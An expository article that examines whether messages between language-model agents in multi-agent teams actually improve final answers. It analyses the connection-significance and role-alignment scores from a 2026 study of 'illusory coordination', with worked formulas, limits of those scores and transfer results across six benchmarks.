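# Do Messages Between Language Model Agents Contribute to the Final Answer? Connection Significance, Illusory Coordination and Other Tests

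## What it means for a message to contribute

In research on language models, a multi-agent system is a set of agents that pass outputs to one another to produce one result. Each agent is a language model with a role and instructions. One model can serve as several agents, each with its own prompt, as in the teams examined in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026). Developers use such systems to answer questions, write code and debate hard problems, hoping that agents that exchange work will do better than an agent working alone. The system may well return the right answer, but it is much harder to find out whether the exchange contributed to it.

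### One team and one question

For example, a team of three agents might work together to answer the question "Which river flows through the city where Mozart died?" The fact finder reads the question and writes that Mozart died in Vienna. The reasoner reads the question and the fact finder's note, and adds that Vienna lies on the Danube. The answer writer reads the question and both notes and returns "the Danube".

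Each note is a message, an output of one agent (the sender) that the system places in the input of another (the receiver). A role is the job that an agent's prompt describes, here finding facts, reasoning or writing the answer. The topology consists of the roles and the links that determine which agents receive whose messages. Researchers often draw it as a graph with an arrow for each link. *MOC* (2026) defines this graph formally and allows no loops within a round, so every agent runs after the agents it depends on. An agent with no incoming arrows, such as the fact finder, works only from its role prompt and the question.

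Any current language model can answer the Mozart question without help. The answer writer may have used both notes, one or neither, and its answer, "the Danube", would look the same. A real example of a neglected message comes from So and colleagues. An agent with the role "Clue Fact Extractor" worked out when two sets of points are linearly separable and answered "True". The next agent, a "Validator", was supposed to check that work but ignored the message, solved the problem from scratch and also answered "True".

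### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

The simplest alternative explanation for a correct answer after a message is that the receiver could already answer correctly without it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages, along with the relevant passages. It answered 159 correctly without any message from another agent. On those questions, a message could confirm the correct answer or lead the model to a wrong one, but there was no error for it to correct.

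Agents can also agree because they run on the same model and read the same question, which makes them likely to reason alike whether or not they talk. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which agents solve an arithmetic problem about rooms. One agent multiplied the seven remaining rooms by seven, and another subtracted 35 from 84. Both had seen only the question, and both got 49. A final agent received four consistent solutions and returned 49. In the paper's reduced team, it received three and again returned 49. No exchange among the four agents had produced their matching answers, although such a match can look like corroboration.

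Models can agree without exchanging messages. This is easiest to see in their mistakes, since two models that are both right must agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs agreed more in their errors when the models shared a developer or architecture, or when both were more accurate.

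Answering the same question can itself cause models to make errors together. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), models had to interpret the behaviour of teammates. A statistical model based only on how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each model was predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate for independent errors. Some models also showed a model-specific excess above this prediction. Mixing models removes that excess but leaves the shared difficulty. Shared evidence has a similar effect. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three different models, and attributes them typically to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading retrieved evidence.

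Messages can also increase agreement between agents. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), agents from one model family often succeeded and failed together even when they worked independently, and arranging agents in a chain or a debate often strengthened this pattern. So if we know only that a team agrees, we can't tell how much of the agreement the messages caused.

The remaining alternative explanation for a team's better answers is extra computation. A team makes more model calls than a single agent and produces more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed an earlier study that covered 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0% correct, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five debaters' first answers, written before any of them had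 read another's, averaged 74.7%. The debate's advantage over a single run is therefore not evidence that debating helped. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) held the number of reasoning tokens equal and found that one agent matched or beat the teams at all but the smallest token budget.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this when all agents receive the same input. Every message then depends only on that input and chance, so it cannot hold information about the answer that the input lacks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that an ideal reader of the input would gain nothing from the messages, under any protocol. Actual models are not ideal readers, and they can improve by working longer on the same text, for example by writing messages. The messages in the Mozart team could therefore produce a real gain that the answer writer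 would also have got by making notes for itself.

### How 70 becomes 72

Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. Researchers report changes in accuracy in percentage points, so a rise from 70% to 72% is a gain of 2 points. Suppose an answer writer gets 70 of 100 questions right alone and 72 right with messages. That gain could have come about in at least two quite different ways.

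| Questions out of 100 | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right with and without messages | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong alone, right with messages (repaired) | 2 | 12 |
| Right alone, wrong with messages (spoiled) | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong with and without messages | 28 | 18 |
| Total right with messages | 72 | 72 |

The messages hardly matter in the left column, but in the right column 22 answers change between right and wrong. A designer who could block the harmful messages and keep the helpful ones would gain up to 12 points there instead of 2.

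The difference also affects what accuracy to expect from another receiver. Let *p* be the receiver's accuracy alone, *r* the chance that messages repair a wrong answer and *s* the chance that they spoil a right one. The change in accuracy is (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *s*, the form that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses for a round of communication. In the right column *r* is 12/30, or 0.40, and *s* is 10/70, or about 0.14, so the formula gives 0.12 − 0.10, the gain of 2 points. The gain is zero when *p* equals *r*/(*r* + *s*), here about 74%. A receiver that is right on 80% of questions alone would lose about 3 points if the two rates stayed the same. They might not, because a better receiver may also be better at rejecting bad messages. In the left column *s* is zero, and if it stayed zero, messages would not lower any receiver's accuracy.

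Real data can look like the right column. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write database queries for 150 problems from the BIRD benchmark, given a description of the database. It solved 58 without a message. With a message from another agent, it corrected 14 wrong answers but got 12 wrong that it had previously solved, for a total of 60, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −5.3 to +8.0 points. Over many repetitions of a study, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true value. This interval includes zero, so the messages could have helped or hurt on average. That does not show that they had no effect, and 26 of the 150 answers changed between right and wrong.

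A model may answer differently when it runs again, so some answers would change even without a message. Gong and colleagues tested for this by comparing two branches that made the same number of model calls, only one of which included the message. On BIRD, 17 right answers became wrong with the message and 2 without it. Researchers need a control of this kind before they attribute repaired or spoiled answers to the message.

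### Four separate questions

"Did the message contribute?" combines several questions that can have different answers. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) measures each of the following separately.

1. Does the message carry information? Positive signaling means that the message depends on what the sender knows or intends to do. The fact finder's note meets this condition if it would have named a different city had the fact finder believed that Mozart died there.
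2. Does the receiver's behaviour depend on the message? This is positive listening. The answer writer listens, in this sense, if removing or changing the note changes what it does.
3. Does the content improve the answer? A receiver can respond to a message and do worse. It can also do better merely because some extra text is present, so the comparison has to involve a message with different content and a check against the correct answers.
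4. Did that content have to come from another agent? If the answer writer could have written "Mozart died in Vienna" for itself with the same amount of computation, the content may have helped while the second agent added nothing.

The terms signaling and listening come from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which studied agents that learn to communicate from scratch. The Validator case looks like signaling without listening, because the message was informative but the receiver didn't follow it. A receiver can also depend on a message without its answer improving. Gong and colleagues audited 82 cases in which a message turned a right answer wrong, and in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the sender's particular wrong answer.

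### The instruments

Researchers who work from transcripts often compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A high value between the reasoner's note and the final answer shows that the two texts are alike. This may be because the answer writer used the note, or because both agents were writing about Vienna and the Danube anyway.

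An LLM judge is a language model that grades text from other models. Tran and Kiela gave their judge the question, the system's answer, the correct answer and a short set of grading rules. Using a judge without the correct answer reintroduces the common-cause problem. Kim and colleagues used models' own answers as the standard for grading other models, and found that such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts the wrong answers they share.

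An ablation removes or disables one part of a system, such as an agent, a link or a message, and measures the change in the result. Because it is an experiment, it can show an effect that a transcript cannot, but it doesn't show what the missing part had been doing. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that when agents were trained with a communication channel, a drop in performance after removing it proves little by itself, because the channel may have helped them learn by adding capacity to the network, even if it never carried communication.

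### What is at stake in practice

Messages add expense and delay because the sender has to generate their tokens and every receiver has to process them. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's accounting, a two-round debate among five agents, in which each agent reads the other four answers before the second round, uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers when prompt and answer are equally long. If the messages contribute nothing, a developer could use the same number of tokens for 20 independent attempts, or save most of them.

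The other risk is that a team passes its tests without cooperating and then meets a task that requires cooperation. So and colleagues use the term illusory coordination for high accuracy with poor cooperation scores. They also kept the teams' roles but replaced the links with ones optimized for other kinds of task. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on MuSiQue, whose questions require joining facts from several documents, but by an average of only 0.4 points on five other benchmarks, so a developer who tested only on those five would hardly have noticed the wrong links.

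Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment shows a sharper contrast. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that every agent could read in full, debate scored within 1.5 points of voting with the same number of tokens. On a task where the evidence was divided among the agents and they had to pool it, debate scored below random guessing among the four options.

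## How connection significance is calculated and what it leaves out

Connection significance is a score for the messages in a transcript, designed by So and colleagues to reveal which ones agents disregard. They define it as how much incoming messages influence an agent's output beyond the contribution of the agent's role and the question. Computing it requires only the texts from the run, a small embedding model and an LLM judge. The researcher doesn't have to run the team of agents again, but has to infer influence from the texts alone.

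### From similarities to a score

The calculation begins with one agent and one question. The agent's prompt contains its role description *p*, the question *q* and messages *x*₁ to *x*ₘ from other agents, and the agent responds with an output *y*. To compare these texts, So and colleagues embed them with a small public encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and compute the cosine similarity (sim) between *y* and each part of the prompt.

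They turn the similarities into weights with a softmax. This function raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each similarity and divides each result by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The weight of message *x*ₖ is

*α*ₖ = exp(sim(*x*ₖ, *y*)) / [exp(sim(*p*, *y*)) + exp(sim(*q*, *y*)) + exp(sim(*x*₁, *y*)) + … + exp(sim(*x*ₘ, *y*))]

The denominator includes the role and the question because they could also explain the output. The messages get less weight when the output more closely resembles the role or the question.

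An LLM judge then gives each message a verdict *s*ₖ, which is +1 if the message is useful to the receiver and −1 if it is not. The judge is GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that also served as the agents in the main experiments. The connection significance of the agent is the sum of its weighted verdicts:

*O* = *α*₁*s*₁ + … + *α*ₘ*s*ₘ

Finally, So and colleagues average *O* over all agents and then over all test questions, which gives one number for a topology on a benchmark. An agent that receives no messages has no terms to sum, so under this formula it counts as zero in the average.

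Suppose an answer writer receives two messages, and the similarities to its output are as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Similarity to output | exp(similarity) | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First message | 0.70 | 2.01 | 0.30 |
| Second message | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| Role description | 0.30 | 1.35 | 0.20 |
| Question | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.27 |

The first message's weight is 2.01 divided by the total of 6.68, or 0.30. If the judge rates both messages useful, the score is 0.30 + 0.22 = +0.52. If it rates only the first useful, the score is +0.08, and if it rates neither useful, −0.52.

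So and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that messages are influential and useful, and a negative score as a sign that they are influential but unhelpful. They take a score near zero to mean that messages have a negligible net impact, which they associate with "small or mixed" weights. On their project page, they state more simply that a score near zero means agents ignore the messages.

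### Role alignment

The second score addresses a different failure. So and colleagues had seen agents drop their assigned roles and all do the same work, and they wanted to measure how well a team keeps its division of labour. For one agent, role alignment is

*R* = sim(*p*, *y*) × (1 − *S*)

where *S* is the mean similarity between the agent's output and the outputs of all the other agents on the same question. *R* is high when the output resembles the agent's role description and differs from what the others wrote. The team's score is again an average over agents and test questions.

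If the two messages in the example came from the only other agents in the team, *S* is the mean of 0.70 and 0.40, or 0.55. Role alignment for the answer writer is then 0.30 × 0.45, or about 0.14.

Copying a useful message raises an agent's connection significance but lowers its role alignment. If the answer writer had stayed closer to the first message, with a similarity of 0.90 instead of 0.70, its connection significance would rise from 0.52 to 0.55 while its role alignment would fall from about 0.14 to 0.11. Using both scores can therefore reveal an agent that merely repeats its predecessor, which would score well on connection significance alone. However, role alignment also falls for agents whose job is to pass on a result in its final form, because their messages have to resemble the ones they receive.

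Role alignment measures how closely an agent's output resembles its role description, which is also different from how well the agent does its job. The team that So and colleagues optimized for legal questions includes an "Answer Synthesizer", whose prompt tells it to return the selected option strictly as an index in brackets. An agent that obeys might write only "(2)", which doesn't resemble its role description. The subject of the text also affects role alignment. The same team's "LegalTextExtractor" has to separate the context of a legal citation from the answer options. On a legal question, its output resembles its role description partly because both are about law. Given a physics problem, it could separate the context from the options just as carefully, but its role alignment would probably fall because its output would be about physics.

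### Ignored messages do not give a score of zero

The project page's interpretation of a score near zero is valid only if the weights can get close to zero. The paper doesn't state limits for the weights, but they can be derived from the formula.

Cosine similarities between texts of this kind mostly lie between 0 and 1. The exponential of 0 is 1 and the exponential of 1 is about 2.72, so one part of the prompt can never have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. With two messages, the lowest total weight occurs when both have a similarity of 0 to the output and the role and question have a similarity of 1. The messages then hold 2 / (2 + 2 × 2.72), or 0.27. In the opposite case they hold 0.73. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of messages:

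| Incoming messages | Lowest total weight | All similarities equal | Highest total weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Cosines can be negative, which widens the range of possible scores, but even if they spanned −1 to 1, each of two messages would score at least 0.12.

Suppose the answer writer in the example ignores both messages and writes an answer with a similarity of 0 to each. With the role and question unchanged, the messages still have a total weight of 0.39. If the judge considers them useful, the agent scores +0.39, compared with +0.52 before. Under the published interpretation, the ignored messages would count as influential and useful.

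To see where a score near zero comes from, let *W* be the total weight of the messages and *v* the share of that weight with a useful verdict. Then

*O* = *W* × (2*v* − 1)

Because *W* is always positive, only *v* can make the score negative, and the score is zero only when *v* is one half. For two messages, *W* can change the size of the score by a factor of at most 2.7. On the usual range of cosines, an agent with a single message scores either above +0.15 or below −0.15, so it cannot score close to zero. An average near zero for a whole team therefore comes mostly from split verdicts, where the judge approves some messages and rejects others, though agents that receive no messages can also contribute to it. Neither case shows that agents ignored what they received.

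Multiplying the cosine similarities by a constant before the softmax would let the weights fall further. The documentation of the library for this type of encoder, Sentence Transformers' *Losses*, explains that cosine similarities occupy a narrow range and that one of its standard training procedures multiplies them by 20. In the worked example, this would give the first message a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.002. A message unlike the output would then get almost no weight, as the project page's interpretation requires, but small differences in similarity would produce large differences in weight. The formula used by So and colleagues applies the softmax to the cosines directly, so all parts of the prompt keep a substantial share.

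### More links, larger scores

The table of limits also shows that the total weight grows with the number of messages, even when the additional messages contain nothing new. If the first message in the example, with a similarity of 0.70, is the only one and the judge approves it, the agent scores 0.39. If two agents send that same message word for word, the score rises to 0.56.

The effect is large enough to matter in comparisons between teams with different links. For example, suppose two teams have five agents each, all similarities are equal and the judge approves every message. In the first team, the agents form a chain, and each one receives only the output of the agent before it. The first agent scores zero and the other four score one third, for an average of 0.27. In the second team, every agent receives the outputs of all earlier agents. The scores are then 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.60 and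 0.67, for an average of 0.42. The second team's average is higher even though nothing in the example makes it better at using messages.

The number of links varies in practice. AgentDropout, which produced the topologies that So and colleagues scored, starts with a densely connected team and removes links that seem redundant, so two training runs can end with different numbers of links. A negative verdict reverses the sign of a message's weight, so a densely connected team with rejected messages will also have a more negative score than a sparse one.

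### The judge's question

The judge's instructions matter more than the similarity formula because only the judge's verdicts can change the sign of the score. The prompt, which So and colleagues publish, contains the problem, the receiver's role description and the sender's message. The judge must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the message could be helpful or provide context for the receiver "to perform its role".

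The prompt lists three things to consider: whether the information is broadly relevant to the problem, whether the receiver can get any value from it even if it is not a perfect fit, and whether it is "non-obstructive", which the prompt defines as not completely irrelevant or nonsense. This standard is lenient, so a vague but relevant remark should pass.

The judge does not get the receiver's output, so it rates what the receiver could have done with the message and would give the same verdict if the receiver had never read it. It doesn't get the final answer or the correct answer either. A message can be relevant and look helpful but still be wrong. Gong and colleagues found that when a message turned a right answer wrong, the receiver had usually adopted the sender's particular mistake. The output then resembles the message, and the judge has good reason to call the message relevant, so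 the harm could raise the score. The judge might notice the mistake, since it is given the problem, but the prompt doesn't ask it to check. In the main experiments, the judge is also the same model as the agents, so it may well share their errors.

The scoring has no neutral option, so an irrelevant message that the receiver sensibly ignored gets −1, just like one that misled it. Under the published interpretation, both would count as influential but unhelpful.

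A different problem arises in domain transfer, when researchers use a topology optimized on one kind of task for another kind, because the agents keep their old role descriptions. For example, the legal team might be given a physics problem about the efficiency of an engine. One of its agents is a "HoldingSelector", whose prompt tells it to choose the legal holding (the ruling on a point of law) that best fits a given legal logic. Suppose another agent sends it a correct calculation of the efficiency, and it uses the result to answer correctly. A judge asked whether the calculation could help the HoldingSelector perform its role could reasonably answer "No", because that role is to select legal holdings. The message would then count against the team, even though the receiver used it and answered correctly.

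The judge could also reach the opposite verdict, because the prompt's question is about the receiver's role but its first consideration is relevance to the problem. These standards usually agree on the task for which a team was built, since the role fits the problem. After domain transfer they can lead to different verdicts, and it isn't clear which one the judge will apply. Some roles also suit new tasks better than others. The team for common-sense questions has a "Fact Retrieval Agent" that gathers verifiable facts and a "LogicalReasoner" that draws conclusions from them. These descriptions suit nearly any question, so the judge should be more likely to approve messages to such agents.

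A negative score after transfer can therefore have at least two causes. The messages may be useless, as when an agent with a legal role looks for a citation in a physics problem and reports that there is none. Or they may help with the problem but not match the agent's outdated role description. The legal team's scores turned negative on four of the five other benchmarks, but the scores don't show which cause was responsible. The paper does not report either of two checks that could help distinguish them. An easy one would be to give the judge the same messages without the role descriptions and count how many verdicts change. Another would be to have people rate a sample of the messages.

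So and colleagues make a stronger claim in their appendix about a team that ran on another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and had negative scores on every benchmark. They conclude that its messages "do not meaningfully contribute to the final answer". The calculation does not support this, because it doesn't measure whether the final answer was right and uses that answer only when scoring the agent that writes it. The conclusion also conflicts with their interpretation of negative scores as a sign of influential but unhelpful messages, since such messages do contribute to the answer by making it worse.

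### Why similar texts do not show influence

Even with a perfect judge, the weights would only measure whether two texts are alike, and two texts can be alike because of a common cause, such as the shared question.

The Validator that ignored its message and solved the problem again is an example of this. Its output and the message both discuss linear separability and end with the same sentence, so their embeddings are probably close and the message would get a large weight. The judge would probably approve the message too, because the Validator's role is to review a proposed answer and it received one. The message would then get a clearly positive score, even though So and colleagues list it as ignored. They do not publish a score for this case, but the score should detect cases like it.

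Including the question in the softmax is a weak safeguard, because similarity to the question takes only a little weight away from the messages. If the output in the worked example repeated the question almost word for word, raising its similarity to the question from 0.60 to 1, the total weight of the messages would fall only from 0.52 to 0.46. More importantly, a question usually doesn't contain its own solution. Two agents that independently derive the same steps will produce texts that are closer to each other than to the question, and the formula will attribute that closeness to the message.

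Agents in other kinds of system can also agree without communicating. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) measured how closely agents' beliefs matched after they had explored the same environment. Agents that exchanged no messages reached a belief convergence of 0.92 by the end. Agents in one of the dialogue conditions reached only 0.51, which the paper attributes to hallucinated content in their messages. Someone who used agreement as a sign of communication would have ranked these two groups the wrong way round, although the study compared beliefs about an environment rather than the text of answers.

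A message can also change the next agent's output without resembling it. The team for multi-hop questions has a fact checker that returns only "VERIFIED" or "FAILED". If "FAILED" causes the next agent to replace its answer with a better one, the new answer will hardly resemble that message. A receiver may also find an error in a message and write the opposite, yet their embeddings may still be close, since "The answer is True" and "The answer is False" differ by only one word.

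To separate influence from a common cause, a researcher needs to know what the receiver would have written without the message or with a different one. A transcript of a single run does not show this.

### Long outputs

The encoder, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, is intended for sentences and short paragraphs, according to its Hugging Face model card. By default, it cuts off text after 256 word pieces (words or parts of words), which is roughly 200 English words. Language models often write more than that when they reason step by step, and they tend to put the answer at the end, where the encoder may drop it. Two outputs with the same opening and different answers can then get the same embedding.

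The limit also affects questions. MuSiQue questions come with long documents, and if a researcher embeds the whole input as the question, only the beginning of the first documents affects the embedding. In describing the score, So and colleagues name the encoder but do not mention splitting long texts into parts, so it is unclear how much of each text was used to compute the similarities.

Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. In the discussion *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* on the encoder's page, Aarsen explained that the developers chose 256 because the training texts were about that long or shorter. He tested several limits on a search benchmark with long documents, scoring ranking quality (higher is better). The encoder scored 0.472 with a limit of 256 word pieces and 0.461 with 512. Its best score, 0.597, came with a limit of only 32. The test concerned search,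 not the comparison of agents' outputs, but it gives little reason to trust this encoder with the later parts of a long text.

The limit can also be easy to miss because, as a user in the same discussion pointed out, the library truncates text without displaying any message. The limit depends on how a researcher loads the encoder, too. In a separate thread, *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, luciancap001 reported getting up to 512 word pieces through a different library, and Aarsen replied that loading the encoder this way gives the poorer performance of the longer setting. So two researchers could apply the same formula to the same transcripts and get different weights. This would usually have a modest effect on connection significance because the weights vary so little, but it could have a larger effect on role alignment, which uses the similarities directly.

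### When the score is useful

Despite these limits, connection significance is useful because it takes little computation. In a team of five agents where each one reads all earlier outputs, there are ten messages per question. Scoring them takes ten judge calls with one-word answers, plus a few embeddings. Removing each message in turn and rerunning the receiver and all later agents would take 20 full model calls per question, and more if the runs were repeated to account for random variation. The score can also be calculated from stored transcripts of systems that nobody can run again.

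So and colleagues use illusory coordination, the label they base on these scores, to diagnose cases where the intended cooperation does not support a team's apparent success. They don't claim that collaboration is always illusory. An imperfect score can serve for diagnosis if someone then reads the transcripts it singles out. The lenient prompt helps because the judge only has to find *some* value in each message. If the judge still rejects most of the message weight, there is probably a mismatch between the messages, the roles and the task that a developer should look at.

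To compare scores, the paper takes a topology optimized for one domain, keeps its links and applies it to all six benchmarks, then divides each score by the highest that topology achieved on any of them. This removes one of the problems, because the number of links is constant within each set of scores and so can't explain why a team does worse on one benchmark than on another. However, the division hides the original scale. A team with raw scores of 0.30 and 0.60 would appear as 0.50 and 1.00, and so would a team with raw scores of 0.05 and 0.10. The paper's tables give no raw values.

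With the links fixed, the total weight of the messages can vary only within the limits above, so large differences between benchmarks must come mainly from the judge's verdicts. But the role descriptions also stay fixed while the task changes, which is when the judge is most likely to reject a message because the receiver's role is out of date. Comparing different teams, each on the task it was built for, would avoid most of that mismatch, but the number of links could then differ again.

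## The study that reported illusory coordination

In a study published in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, So and colleagues examined adaptive multi-agent systems, in which an algorithm uses example questions to choose a team's roles, its links or both. Building such a team takes many model calls, so developers would rather reuse one team for many kinds of task. So and colleagues wanted to know how well a team built for one kind of task performs on other kinds, and whether its agents still cooperate when it performs well.

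### Two ways to build a team

One of the two algorithms they tested, AgentDropout (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), removes agents and links from a densely connected team. It first gives each possible link a weight of 0.5, the probability of including that link in a trial team. It samples trial teams, has them answer training questions and raises the weights of links that occur in successful teams. It then removes from each round of communication the agents whose links have the lowest total weight. Finally, it resets the weights of the remaining links, learns them again with a penalty on complex patterns and deletes the weakest links. The original experiments used removal rates of 10% and 20%.

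Because AgentDropout doesn't write the role descriptions, So and colleagues got them from AgentInit, a program in which one model proposes roles, another criticizes them, and a selection step chooses a team for its relevance to the task and its diversity. Each team started with five agents.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction. It starts with a single model call that has no prompt, and writes the whole workflow as a short program. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the best workflows so far, or the original one, and a language model makes one change to it, such as rewording a prompt or adding a step that reviews an answer or takes a vote. The algorithm then runs the new workflow five times on validation questions and records whether the change helped, so that later rounds can build on successes and avoid repeating failures. It stops after at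 most 20 rounds and returns the best workflow, which may still have very few steps.

Wang and colleagues had already tested whether their topologies transfer, but only among four mathematics benchmarks. Topologies optimized on one benchmark averaged between 72.5% and 73.2% across all four, compared with 73.4% when the training and test benchmarks matched. They cautioned that unfamiliar domains would still need carefully designed roles and prompts. In their study, So and colleagues tested what happens without such roles and prompts.

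### Six benchmarks and two models

| Domain | Benchmark | Task | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Legal | CaseHOLD | Choose the holding that fits a citation | 1,000 |
| Detective | COM² | Reason about a crime from clues and constraints | 1,004 |
| Multi-hop | MuSiQue | Join facts from several long documents | 405 |
| Science | SciBench | Solve university-level problems | 552 |
| Mathematics | TheoremQA | Apply theorems to problems | 555 |
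| Commonsense | StrategyQA | Answer yes or no by combining facts | 229 |

So and colleagues optimized a topology on questions from one benchmark, using 60 for AgentDropout and 100 for AFlow, and then tested it on all six benchmarks without further changes. They also optimized topologies on the same total number of questions drawn from a mixture of the six domains. They ran the whole process three times, from training to test, and averaged the results. They mainly used GPT-oss-20B for the agents and repeated the work with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used a separate model, xVerify-9B-C, to check whether each final answer was right.

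More examples of the same kind would probably not have improved transfer much. When So and colleagues used 200 questions instead of 60 to learn the topology, average accuracy on the unfamiliar benchmarks changed by between −4.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the training domain.

### Accuracy after transfer

These are the percentages of correct answers for AgentDropout with GPT-oss-20B. Each row is one topology, and bold marks its own domain.

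| Optimized on | Legal | Detective | Multi-hop | Science | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | **63.5** | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective | 53.4 | **47.9** | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Multi-hop | 63.2 | 49.0 | **58.4** | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | **38.9** | 62.8 | 47.5 |
| Maths | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | **63.8** | 75.1 |
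| Commonsense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | **72.5** |
| Mixture | 60.2 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 41.1 | 64.4 | 75.3 |

The legal topology scored 41.8% on science questions, higher than the science topology's 38.9%. The topology built for the task scored highest only on legal and multi-hop questions.

So and colleagues call the loss of accuracy after transfer topological overfitting. Their evidence is that the legal topology scored 63.5% on legal questions but averaged 55.8% on the other five benchmarks. This comparison is misleading because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. The topologies built for those five benchmarks averaged only 56.3% on their own benchmarks, about half a point better than the legal topology. With Qwen3, the legal topology averaged 49.6% on the same five benchmarks, while the topologies built for them averaged 45% or 47%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.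 The summary table gives the science topology 34.1% on its own benchmark, but the three listed runs scored between 42.3% and 42.7%. The appendix describes the legal topology's accuracy with Qwen3 as plummeting to 39.1% on science, but the results table gives 47.8%, the highest science score of any AgentDropout topology on that model.

The commonsense topology does fail badly on science. It scored 0.1%, and in two of the three runs it got only one of the 552 questions right. Its "Answer Synthesizer" is told to return only true or false, or yes or no, while SciBench questions ask for numbers. The other agents may have worked out the right number before the last one replaced it with "True". The AFlow topology for commonsense used the prompt "Answer the following question with only one word", which allows a number, and it scored 34.2% on science.

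Formatting errors are common in these systems. So and colleagues ran their experiments on MASLab, a shared codebase. On two of three benchmarks, an error analysis in *MASLab* (2025) attributed more than half the failures of another system, AgentVerse, to wrongly formatted output. Those errors prevented the system from giving any final answer, a more basic fault than answering "True" to a physics problem. In both cases, though, low accuracy is weak evidence about how well the agents exchanged information.

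### Role alignment and connection significance after transfer

So and colleagues computed the two internal scores only for AgentDropout. They define illusory coordination as a setting with high accuracy but low role alignment, low or negative connection significance, or both. The table gives connection significance with GPT-oss-20B, with each value divided by the highest in its row.

| Optimized on | Legal | Detective | Multi-hop | Science | Maths | Commonsense |
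|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal | **1.00** | 0.07 | −1.79 | −2.07 | −1.89 | −1.56 |
| Detective | 0.90 | **1.00** | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Multi-hop | 1.00 | 0.96 | **0.15** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Science | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.57 | **1.00** | 0.77 | −0.07 |
| Maths | −0.12 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 1.00 | **0.88** | 0.48 |
| Commonsense | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.90 | **0.81** |
| Mixture | 0.69 | 0.99 | −0.23 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

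The main example of illusory coordination is the legal topology when applied to science questions. It has the highest accuracy in the column, but its role alignment is only 22% of its value on legal questions, and its connection significance is strongly negative. The pattern also appears with Qwen3, where the legal topology's connection significance is positive on legal questions and negative on all five other benchmarks.

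The scores can also be high when accuracy is poor. The detective topology kept 82% of its role alignment on commonsense questions but answered only 19.5% of them correctly. The commonsense topology reached its highest connection significance on science, the benchmark where it answered almost no questions correctly. So and colleagues interpret this topology's positive scores as evidence that its agents make robust use of messages. They may be right if the agents cooperated well and the last one failed only in formatting the answer. But in that case, a developer can't rely on a high score as a sign that the team answers questions correctly.

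Neither the paper nor the project page gives raw scores, even for individual runs, so readers can't use the tables to rank the topologies by how well their agents cooperate. The project page also says that all in-domain values are 1.00, which is wrong for several rows. For example, the multi-hop topology has a value of 0.15 on its own benchmark because its maximum came on legal questions.

The reported ratio still limits what the missing values could be. Connection significance cannot fall below −1, because the messages to an agent always have a total weight of less than 1. If the legal topology's score on science was −2.07 times its score on legal questions, its legal score must have been below 0.48. If *v* is the share of message weight that the judge approved on legal questions, and messages had about the same total weight on both benchmarks, then 2.07 × (2*v* − 1) can be at most 1, so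 *v* was at most 0.74. The judge therefore rejected at least a quarter of the message weight even in the domain the topology was built for, and the ratio of −2.07 looks large partly because the legal score was modest.

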